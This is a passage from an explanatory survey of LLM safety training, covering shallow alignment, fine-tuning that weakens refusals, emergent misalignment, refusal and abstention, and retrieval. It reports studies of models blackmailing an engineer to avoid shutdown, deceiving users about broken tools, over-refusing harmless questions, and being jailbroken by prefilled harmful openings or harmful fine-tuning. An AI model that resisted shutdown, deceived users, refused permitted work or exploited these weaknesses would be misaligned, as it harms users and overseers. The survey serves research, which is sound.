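The team then trained the models further, on either ten toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones, and reported that toxicity stayed low, whereas it had returned with older methods. This is closer to removal than what Lee and colleagues found. But the largest model in the study had 2 billion weights, and offensive language is partly a matter of style, so the result is weak evidence that the same method could erase a body of knowledge, such as how to forge a prescription. Erasing knowledge is the aim of the wider family of methods called unlearning.

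### The first few tokens

Safety training leaves a visible mark on how answers begin. In tests by Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers supplied such openings to the base versions of Llama-2 and Google's Gemma, which had no safety training, and let them continue. The table shows how often the resulting answers were harmful:

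| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Untrained models can finish a refusal because they have learned from ordinary text, in which people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to give instructions. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by changing only the opening. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is the product of two factors, one for its first token and one for the rest:

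$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \times p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose a model starts an answer about forging with probability 0.21 and, once it has started, gives the method with probability 0.95. The overall probability of giving the method is then about 0.20. Training can bring this down to 0.012 by cutting the first probability to 0.0126 and leaving the second at 0.95. Ordinary tests would show a large improvement, but the model would still give the method 95% of the time once it had started such an answer.

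To find out whether real training works like this, Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written for them. They gave the same text to the trained and untrained versions of each model and compared their next-token probabilities at every position $k$ in the answer:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

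In the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer. The researchers named this pattern shallow alignment. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a newer Llama model, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5. It stayed above zero, so training had some effect on the later tokens too.

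As the two factors predict, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered harmfully more often when the researchers supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer. The rate rose from almost zero in the ordinary test to 42% with five tokens and 57% with forty. Many deliberate attacks work by making such an opening more likely, but it can also occur by chance. When the researchers varied the random sampling settings, the harmful rate on the same requests was 55%. The settings that Bianchi and colleagues used would have hidden this weakness.

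#### Training the model to recover

If training covers only the opening, one remedy is to train on answers that have already gone wrong. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples, each with a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. Half the time, training used the refusal alone. Otherwise it placed the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, with $k$ anywhere from 1 to 100, and minimised

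$$-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

In the resulting text, which no person would write, a set of instructions breaks off in the middle and turns into an apology. To protect the model's other abilities, the researchers mixed in ordinary instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers.

After five harmful tokens, the retrained Llama-2 continued harmfully 2.8% of the time instead of 42%, and after forty tokens 4.5% instead of 57%. Under varied sampling settings, the rate fell from 55% to 11%. The model's scores on six tests of general ability changed little. The largest drop was from 51.8 to 49.5 on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday instructions. *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* (O'Regan, 2025), a Princeton University article, describes a trade-off between safety and usefulness, which Peter Henderson, one of the researchers, calls "a careful balancing act".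 The six tests show little loss of usefulness, but none of them measures over-refusal, where one would expect the loss to appear.

Deeper training still suppresses harmful behaviour rather than removing it. Fine-tuning the retrained model on harmful examples undid its safety much as before. Prateek Mittal, another of the researchers, told O'Regan that deep alignment is necessary for stronger defences but not sufficient.

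#### Why training stops early

Qi and colleagues blamed the training data. People who write example answers don't write ones that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to start with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises it for what would have followed.

Bach and colleagues proposed that the cause lies in how models learn. Each token of an answer influences all the tokens after it, so weights that affect early tokens receive corrections from many terms of the loss, while weights that affect only late tokens receive few. On this account, training has less effect on the end of an answer than on its beginning.

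A third explanation is that refusals are predictable. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out that once an answer has begun "I cannot", the model already gives the rest a high probability, even before fine-tuning. Training pushes up a token's score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so the push is 19 times as large for an unlikely "cannot" at probability 0.05 as for a later word at probability 0.95. The paper's proof assumes that later words become almost certain. In the paper's measurements on two Llama models, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5, so the real effect is milder than in the proof.

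The recovery examples worked, which favours the explanations based on data and predictability. They put a refusal up to 100 tokens into an answer, where it was very surprising, and 256 of them were enough to change the model. If late positions were hard to train regardless of their content, the examples should have worked less well.

Lyu and colleagues also argue that depth is the wrong target, because an answer can turn harmful at any point, even after a long refusal. A model would instead need to learn to recover wherever it goes wrong. Reasoning before answering may help. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, much as deliberative alignment does. It reports that divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the answers to safety questions and low on general ones, so shallow alignment isn't inevitable. But divergence measures how much a model has changed, not whether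 it has become safer, so Qi and colleagues confirmed their own result with separate tests.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

A company that takes a safety-trained model and fine-tunes it for its own purposes moves the weights again. The pharmacy might train its assistant on thousands of summarised customer conversations, none of them harmful, and find that it has become more willing to explain forgery. Whether this happens seems to depend on the model, the data and the training settings. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, saw almost no effect in one such test, while Qi and colleagues and Bach and colleagues saw large ones:

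| Harmless training data | Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.5% | 23.4% | Qi and colleagues |
| Conversation summaries | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | 1.8% | 2.0% | Qi and colleagues |
| Database queries | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.5% | 15.4% | Qi and colleagues |
| School maths problems | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.5% | 3.3% | Qi and colleagues |
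| General instructions | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | Bach and colleagues |
| General instructions | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 24.7% | Bach and colleagues |
| News classification | Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.0% | 8.0% | Wang, Shi and colleagues |

The studies used different sets of harmful requests, so only the change within each row is meaningful. The two Qwen rows are the most useful to compare because they start from the same model. General instructions may do more damage than news classification because they train the model to comply with all kinds of requests. But Bach and colleagues also used a learning rate nearly seven times higher, and the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Either difference could explain the gap. A developer cannot predict the damage from knowing that the data are harmless, and so has to repeat the safety tests after every round of fine-tuning.

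If safety depends so heavily on the opening of an answer, limiting how much fine-tuning changes the opening should protect it. Qi and colleagues added a penalty for changing the probabilities of the first five tokens and repeated the training on conversation summaries. Harmful answers rose only to 3.2%, compared with 23.4% without the penalty, and the summaries were almost as good as without it. The penalty reduced performance more on maths problems, where accuracy fell from 41.7% to 37.4%.

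Wang, Shi and colleagues protected particular tokens instead of positions. They compared a safety-trained Qwen model with its base version on refusals of harmful requests and picked the 50 tokens whose probability the safety training had raised most, including "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Raising the scores of these tokens in the base model cut harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of random tokens made little difference. A model biased this strongly towards "cannot" would presumably refuse many harmless requests too, but the experiment shows how much a safety score can depend on a few common words.

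Their method, PACT, adds a penalty when later training moves the probabilities of these tokens away from those of the safety-trained model. It helps most when some of the new data are harmful. With 500 harmful examples among 5,000, ordinary fine-tuning on news classification raised harmful answers from 7% to 95%. PACT held them to 13.5%, while accuracy fell from 89.9% to 89.1%. On maths problems with the same share of harmful data, 29.5% of answers were still harmful with PACT. When the news data contained nothing harmful, there was hardly any damage to prevent, and PACT lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 88.6%. Filtering out harmful examples is therefore the better first step for a company that can do it.

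### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on one subject can also change how a model behaves on others. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code led it to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and looked for its cause.

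The OpenAI researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set of answers at a time, then asked each resulting model 44 unrelated questions. They counted as misaligned any answer that showed an intent to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Only the incorrect answers caused misalignment, and they did so in every field. One model, trained on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones.

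This was more than a loss of refusals, because a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training changed in the same way. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many simpler features that each tend to respond to one kind of text. One feature, which responded most strongly to the speech of morally dubious characters, was more active in all the misaligned models. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's internal state produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' internal states led them to give fewer such answers.

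The researchers' explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the imitation of a character who would give bad advice, including that character's other habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four openly available models and searched a million web documents for text that would activate them. The search turned up recurring stories about villains and domination. Safety training had evidently not removed what the models learned from such stories.

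*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across test questions. Most of OpenAI's demonstrations used deliberately wrong text generated by a model. When the company fine-tuned on ordinary text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was somewhat incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Data that is only partly wrong can still cause misalignment. It appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, while for code it took three quarters. A pharmacy that fine-tunes on old leaflets should therefore check how many of the doses are out of date, even if accidental errors prove less harmful than deliberate ones.

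Retraining the insecure-code model on only about 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment score almost to zero, and a similar amount of good health advice did nearly as well. But the health advice mostly suppressed the broad misalignment, and the model retrained on it still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

Emergent misalignment shows that a model's refusals are not enough to establish that it is safe. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that misaligned models can still refuse direct harmful requests while giving worse answers to open-ended questions. A safety test made up of direct requests could therefore pass them. Even a test with the right questions can miss the early stages. In the OpenAI experiments, when only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature for dubious characters was already more active but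 the misalignment score was still zero.

### Good behaviour in new situations

The effects of good training might spread as those of bad training can. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training older Claude models to avoid this behaviour. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas carried over better. It cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the test puts the model itself in the dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

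The failure of training on test-like examples is a reason to be cautious about safety scores in general. A developer who responds to a bad result by adding similar examples to the training data will probably get a better score next time, whether or not the model has improved anywhere else. A new test that differs in form from anything in the training data gives better evidence of broader improvement.

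Training a model on documents can also change what it learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts discussing a specification of how they should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier texts discussed. The examples alone evidently don't determine which general rule a model should draw from them.

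### Knowledge the model never had

The surest way to keep knowledge out of the weights is not to train on it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

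The filtered models also resisted the researchers' attempts to teach them the missing material, for as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. The researchers put this at more than ten times the resistance of existing methods applied after pretraining. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, six steps of training on harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful answers from 1.5% to 88%. The first result concerns knowledge and the second concerns willingness to answer, but the gap is about what one would expect if learning a subject takes more training than dropping a habit of refusing.

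Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help a company that starts from a finished model. It also withholds the knowledge from everyone, including researchers with a good reason to use it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a possible compromise, a form of pretraining that confines dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses) to separate modules. A developer can switch these modules off for most users and on for those with permission.

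Even when information is truly absent from a model, it is absent only from the weights. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the context, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. The Frontier Model Forum's warning about filtering therefore held for information supplied in the context, but much less for further training.

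## Refusal and abstention: declining what is harmful or unknown

Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant gives two customers the same reply: "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." One asked how to forge a prescription, and the other asked for the maximum dose of pelmirol for a child, which appears nowhere in the model's training data. The first reply is a refusal, because the model declines a harmful request whether or not it could answer. The second is an abstention, because the model lacks the answer. The two look the same in the transcript, but adding information to the context can distinguish them. The assistant should state the dose once it has a leaflet that lists it, but should still decline to explain forgery even if it has a forger's manual.

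| Request | If the assistant declines | If it answers |
|---|---|---|
| How to forge a prescription | Correct refusal | Harmful output |
| How to store sleeping pills safely | Over-refusal | Correct answer |
| A dose the model does not know | Correct abstention | Hallucination |
| A dose the model knows | Needless abstention | Correct answer |

Fine-tuning that simply makes "I'm sorry" more likely will reduce harmful output and hallucinations, but also cause over-refusals and needless abstentions. The training examples have to show the model when to decline. This is harder for abstention because "I don't know" is a good example only for a model that lacks the fact, whereas a refusal to explain forgery is a good example for any model. Developers therefore have to find out what each model knows before they can write the training data.

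### Measuring over-refusal

The best-known test of over-refusal is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). It has 250 harmless questions of ten types that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process. It also includes 200 similar questions that are harmful, so that a model can't get a perfect score by answering everything. With Meta's standard system prompt, Llama-2-70b-chat fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 22%. Without that prompt, it fully refused only 14%, which means that the prompt, rather than the model's weights, caused much of the overcaution.

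XSTest has 250 questions, few enough for people to write and grade by hand. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used language models to write 80,000 prompts. The models rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones that still sounded dangerous, then voted to remove any that were still harmful. Across the tested models, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was close to 0.9, so the models that looked safest at the time were mostly the ones that refused more of everything. With so many prompts, some are probably borderline, and refusing those may be reasonable.

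*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides data for both testing and training models on harmless requests that sound harmful. It contains about 16,000 such requests, with answers that include reasoning about the context before the help itself. Fine-tuning on these answers reduced needless refusals without a noticeable loss of safety. Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples lacked this kind of data.

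A low over-refusal rate can affect more people than an equally low unsafe-response rate, because harmless questions are so much more common. Suppose the pharmacy gets 10,000 harmless questions on sensitive subjects for every 100 requests for help with forgery. At the rates Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.1 in its consumer app (0.34% over-refusal and 0.47% unsafe), the assistant would wrongly refuse 34 harmless questions and help with about 0.5 forgery requests on average. That may well be the right balance, given how much harm a forged prescription can do, but a developer who looks only at the two percentages would not see how many more customers over-refusal affects.

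### Safe completions

A model that can only comply or refuse can handle a plain request to forge a prescription, but it does badly when someone asks what security features a prescription has. A trainee pharmacist or a forger could ask this, so the model has to guess who is asking. A general answer is harmless, but a detailed one is useful to a forger.

OpenAI's alternative, which *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes, grades the answer instead of the request. The model first learns from example answers that reason about the written policy, much as in deliberative alignment. In reinforcement learning, each new answer then gets a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

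$$r = h \times s$$

The safety score drops further for more serious violations. Helpfulness includes doing the task, but also indirect help, such as explaining the limit and suggesting a safe alternative. With invented scores, possible answers to the question about security features might compare like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for copying each feature | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
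| An overview with somewhat too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| A general overview and how pharmacists check | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| A refusal that suggests official training material | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| A bare refusal | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

The general overview earns the highest reward. For an outright request to forge a prescription, no direct help is safe, so the best answer is a refusal that offers something else. Under this reward, a bare refusal scores almost as low as harmful instructions, so training pushes the model to say something useful. How well this works depends heavily on whether the grader can tell when an answer gives too much detail.

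OpenAI tested the method in controlled experiments and by comparing gpt-5-thinking with o3, an earlier reasoning model trained to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* reports that in both tests, safety improved on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, the remaining failures were less severe, and the answers were considerably more helpful. The controlled experiments are the better evidence, since GPT-5 improved on o3 in many other ways that could explain the gains in the product comparison.

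OpenAI found that the faster gpt-5-main gave significantly fewer unsafe answers than GPT-4o to requests about violent and nonviolent crime, and credited safe completions for the improvement. But gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual exploitation violations to be of low severity.

By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra had become safer without becoming less helpful, and that it answered legitimate requests with fewer refusals and judgmental caveats than the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI's main safety measure, now called the "safe completion rate", counts only whether an answer or action breaks the policy, so even a bare refusal passes. Only the separate measure of helpfulness shows whether the model has learned to do more than refuse.

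Grading each answer on its own can also miss harm that is spread across a conversation, because a forger can ask ten questions that are each harmless. OpenAI therefore tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. It has also trained Astra to refuse more kinds of requests from users it has flagged as high-risk, and to apply stricter rules to those it believes are under 18. Safe completions were originally meant to avoid judging the user's intent, but OpenAI has evidently found some judgement about the user necessary.

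*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's internal state during writing so that the model still refuses but adds an explanation and a constructive alternative. If asked how to forge a prescription, such a model would decline and then explain how to get one from a doctor.

### Teaching a model new facts

Changing how willing the model is to answer won't give it the children's dose of pelmirol, which it doesn't know. The pharmacy could fine-tune the model on the missing figure, but early evidence suggested that this has a side effect. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-M each factual question repeatedly, with different examples in the context. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on question-and-answer sets with different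 shares of unknown facts.

The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As they learned the unknown facts, they began to give wrong answers to other questions that the original model could answer, and this damage grew roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, but by then the copies had not learned most of the unknown facts.

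One explanation is that when the right answer in the training data is often one the model has no basis for, the model learns to produce plausible answers without a basis. Another is that new facts overwrite old ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) supports the second explanation. In experiments with invented biographies, fine-tuning small models on new people quickly damaged what they had learned about the others. Both explanations could be true, and neither study shows how large the effect is in the much bigger models of late 2026. The concern applies to a pharmacy that trains its assistant on thousands of new leaflets, since training on a single dose would hardly matter.

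Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know" in the training data. When half the facts in the training set were unknown, the ordinary version of the model answered every test question and got 43% right. The version trained to abstain answered about 59% of the questions and got 62% of those right. As a share of all questions, its right answers fell from 43% to about 36%, while its wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Abstaining is therefore well worth the lost right answers for questions about doses, where a wrong answer can do harm, but not for a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers.

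### Fewer errors, or more abstentions

Fine-tuning can also reduce errors without teaching any new facts. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had a model write several answers to the same question and ranked them by accuracy, either by checking each claim against Wikipedia or by measuring how consistently the model gave the same answer when asked about the claim again. They then used direct preference optimisation to make the more accurate answers more likely. Compared with Llama-2-7B-Chat, the resulting model made 58% fewer factual errors in biographies and 40% fewer in answers to medical questions. The consistency method uses no outside source of truth. It works to the extent that a model's answers vary more when it is guessing than when it knows, so it would not correct the old pelmirol limit, which the model gives consistently.

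OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on open-ended questions, even without web browsing. The improvement was much smaller on SimpleQA, a set of hard questions with short answers, where gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of questions wrongly, compared with 46% for o3. This may be because a model writing a biography can omit a date it is unsure of, but a model asked for that date can't omit it and still answer the question.

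To train a model to abstain on a specific question, developers first have to find the gaps in its knowledge. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) compares the model's own answers with the correct ones and adds an expression of certainty or uncertainty to each training example accordingly. Meta used a related procedure for Llama 3, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024):

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data and have the model write a factual question about it.
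2. Sample several answers from the model without showing it the passage.
3. Use the passage to grade the answers.
4. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, write a training example in which the model declines to answer.

It is easier to teach a model to admit that something is missing from its context. During training, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking impossible tasks, such as ones that required a broken browsing tool, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. In tests with a broken browsing tool, gpt-5-thinking responded deceptively 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3. When the question was about a missing image, the rates were 9% for gpt-5-thinking and 87% for o3. A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to admit that its search tool was unavailable.

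Progress was slower on *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a broader test of questions that are unanswerable, underspecified or based on a false premise. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. An error code appears in the context, but a model has to use its own knowledge to recognise a false premise.

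Some training makes abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues found that fine-tuning for reasoning reduced models' ability to abstain by 24% on average. *The Reasoning Trap* (Li, 2025) found a related fault. Reinforcement learning for reasoning improved performance on tasks, but it also made models more likely to invent a tool or use an irrelevant one when no suitable tool was available. This happened even when the training consisted only of mathematics. Direct preference optimisation reduced the fault but also made the model less useful. The damage does not seem inevitable, since Astra, a reasoning model, does far better than its predecessors when a tool is missing. There are also signs of progress in ordinary use. OpenAI replayed real ChatGPT conversations and predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would conceal its uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5 (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

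### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations persist because tests reward guessing. They say pretraining leaves a model unable to tell some true statements from false ones. For instance, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on those. But nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to train the model to guess.

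Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs $k$ points. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$E = p - k(1 - p)$$

Under ordinary right-or-wrong marking, $k$ is 0. A guess with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6, and abstaining scores 0. Even a 1% guess is better than abstaining. With a penalty of 3, the same 60% guess has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. In general, answering is worthwhile only if

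$$p > \frac{k}{1 + k}$$

which is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks adopt such penalties and state them in the instructions, so that a model can adjust how cautious it is.

The results that OpenAI published for SimpleQA show how much the marking matters. The last column applies a penalty of 3 to them:

| Model, without web access | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 3 |
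|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | −0.65 |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | −0.84 |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | −0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | −1.12 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −2.01 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −0.56 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | −0.82 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. With the penalty, gpt-5-thinking-mini has the best score of all seven models. Every score is negative, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would beat them all. This comparison is partly unfair, since nobody had told the models about the penalty and the questions are deliberately hard.

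The table also illustrates an objection to the proposal. With a penalty of 3, a model that gets 11% of the questions right scores about the same as one that gets 54% right. Many users would prefer the second model and check its answers. The right penalty depends on how much harm an error does, which is a lot for a dose and little for a list of possible cat names. Stating the penalty in each test deals with this in principle, but customers rarely state one when they ask a question.

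The model also needs a good estimate of $p$. If it treats a 60% guess as 90% certain, it will answer despite a penalty of 3. Some hallucination seems to have little to do with grading. Li found that models invented tools more often when switched from answering directly to thinking step by step, with no further training, so a change in grading could not explain the increase.

Xing also raises a commercial objection in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (2025), arguing that users would leave if a chatbot said "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. This is plausible for a general chatbot, but less so for a pharmacy's, because customers can ask a pharmacist instead. Xing also assumes that the model must either guess or give up, when it could often look the answer up.

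Developers can put the penalty for errors into the training reward without waiting for benchmarks to change. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. This produced about 29% fewer hallucinations than ordinary reinforcement learning. A penalty of 1 is mild, since a guess with a 60% chance of being right still has an expected reward of 0.2, which is more than the reward for abstaining. A pharmacy would probably want a larger penalty. The result supports Kalai and colleagues' central claim that incentives affect how much a model guesses, but it doesn't show that benchmark scores led developers to choose the wrong incentives.

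### Factual errors in GPT-6.1 Terra

In late October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a fast and relatively cheap model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* advertises a significant improvement in factuality. According to Crónica Viva's *OpenAI presenta GPT-6.1 Terra, con mejor comprensión visual y menos errores factuales* (2026), a Peruvian news report, the error rate on an internal OpenAI benchmark was 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 16.7% for GPT-6.1 Terra when the model was set to do little reasoning before it answered.

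The benchmark is probably OpenAI's test on conversations flagged by users, the only hallucination test listed in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI explained in July that it collects ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error, and removes identifying details. It then measures how often a model's response contains any factual error, and how often the response repeats the reported error. If the 16.7% is the first measure, about one response in six contained at least one error. OpenAI chose these questions because earlier models had got them wrong, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

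As in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, choosing questions this way may exaggerate progress if some of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.6 Terra itself. This could explain some of the drop of 37 percentage points, but probably not all of it, because the drop is so large.

A lower error rate also doesn't show whether the model knows more, abstains more or simply makes fewer claims. Suppose that each response contains ten claims and that errors are independent. An error rate of 53.6% per response then corresponds to about 7.4% per claim, and 16.7% corresponds to about 1.8%. But a model that still got 7.4% of its claims wrong could also reach 16.7% by making only two or three claims per response. The difference would matter to the customer asking about pelmirol, because only a model that knew more could give the dose.

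When OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations, the gains were largest at very low reasoning settings. If Terra follows the same pattern, its improvement over its predecessor will be smaller at higher settings.

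## Retrieval: how outside documents change what a model writes

A model that has learned to abstain can reply that it doesn't have the current limit for pelmirol, but the customer still has no answer. Retrieval can supply one if the pharmacy's document store contains the current leaflet. Suppose the document store holds 3,000 leaflets and a customer asks, "What's the most pelmirol I can take in a day?" The system has to find the one sentence in those leaflets that answers the question.

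### From question to context

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts every leaflet into passages, because a short passage is easier to match to a question than a whole leaflet and takes up less of the context. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), who named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. The baseline in *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) uses passages of 300 tokens with a 20% overlap, so a sentence that falls on a boundary will usually appear whole in one of the two passages.

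The retriever then ranks the passages by their relevance to the question. The older way to do this is to count shared words. The usual formula, BM25, adds up one term for each word $w$ in the question:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{w} \ln\left(1 + \frac{N - n_w + 0.5}{n_w + 0.5}\right) \cdot \frac{f_w (k_1 + 1)}{f_w + k_1 (1 - b + b\,\ell)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of passages in the store, $n_w$ is the number that contain the word, $f_w is the number of times the word occurs in this passage, and $\ell$ is the passage's length divided by the average length. The logarithm makes rare words count more. If 12 of 30,000 passages contain "pelmirol" and 18,000 contain "take", a match on "pelmirol" counts about 15 times as much. The fraction increases with each mention of the word, but each further mention adds less. With $k_1$ at 1.2, a common setting, ten mentions in a passage of average length count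 about twice as much as one. The constant $b$ sets how strongly the formula penalises long passages.

BM25 works well for drug names, but unlike embeddings, it can't match "the most I can take in a day" with "maximum daily dose". An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It is trained so that a question and the passages that answer it get vectors that point in similar directions. The system computes the vector $d(z)$ of each passage $z$ in advance. When a question $x$ arrives, it computes the question's vector $q(x)$ and scores each passage by the inner product $d(z) \cdot q(x)$, which is larger the more closely the two vectors align.

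Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 44.0% of questions that people had typed into Google when they used embeddings for retrieval, and 31.8% when they used BM25. BM25 did slightly better at checking factual claims, at 75.1% compared with 74.5%, perhaps because the claims were full of names. Questions about medicines resemble the Google questions but are also full of names, so a pharmacy might reasonably run both retrievers and merge the results.

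Both methods score a passage without reading it alongside the question. A reranker does read the two together, which is more accurate but too slow for a whole store, so the system applies it only to the leading candidates. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, reranked the top 25 passages and gave the best five to a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. They measured its accuracy on three sets of factual questions:

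| Retriever | Without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 51.2% | 59.3% |
| Embeddings | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The reranker helped much more after BM25, probably because BM25 had left more of the useful passages below fifth place.

Finally, the software joins an instruction, the chosen passages and the question into one text. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) gives an example instruction: "You should only use the following documents." Nothing enforces this, and An and colleagues found that models frequently added knowledge from their training anyway.

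### Three ways to change the next token

Lewis and colleagues did not put all the passages in one context. They ran the model separately with each passage and averaged the resulting probabilities:

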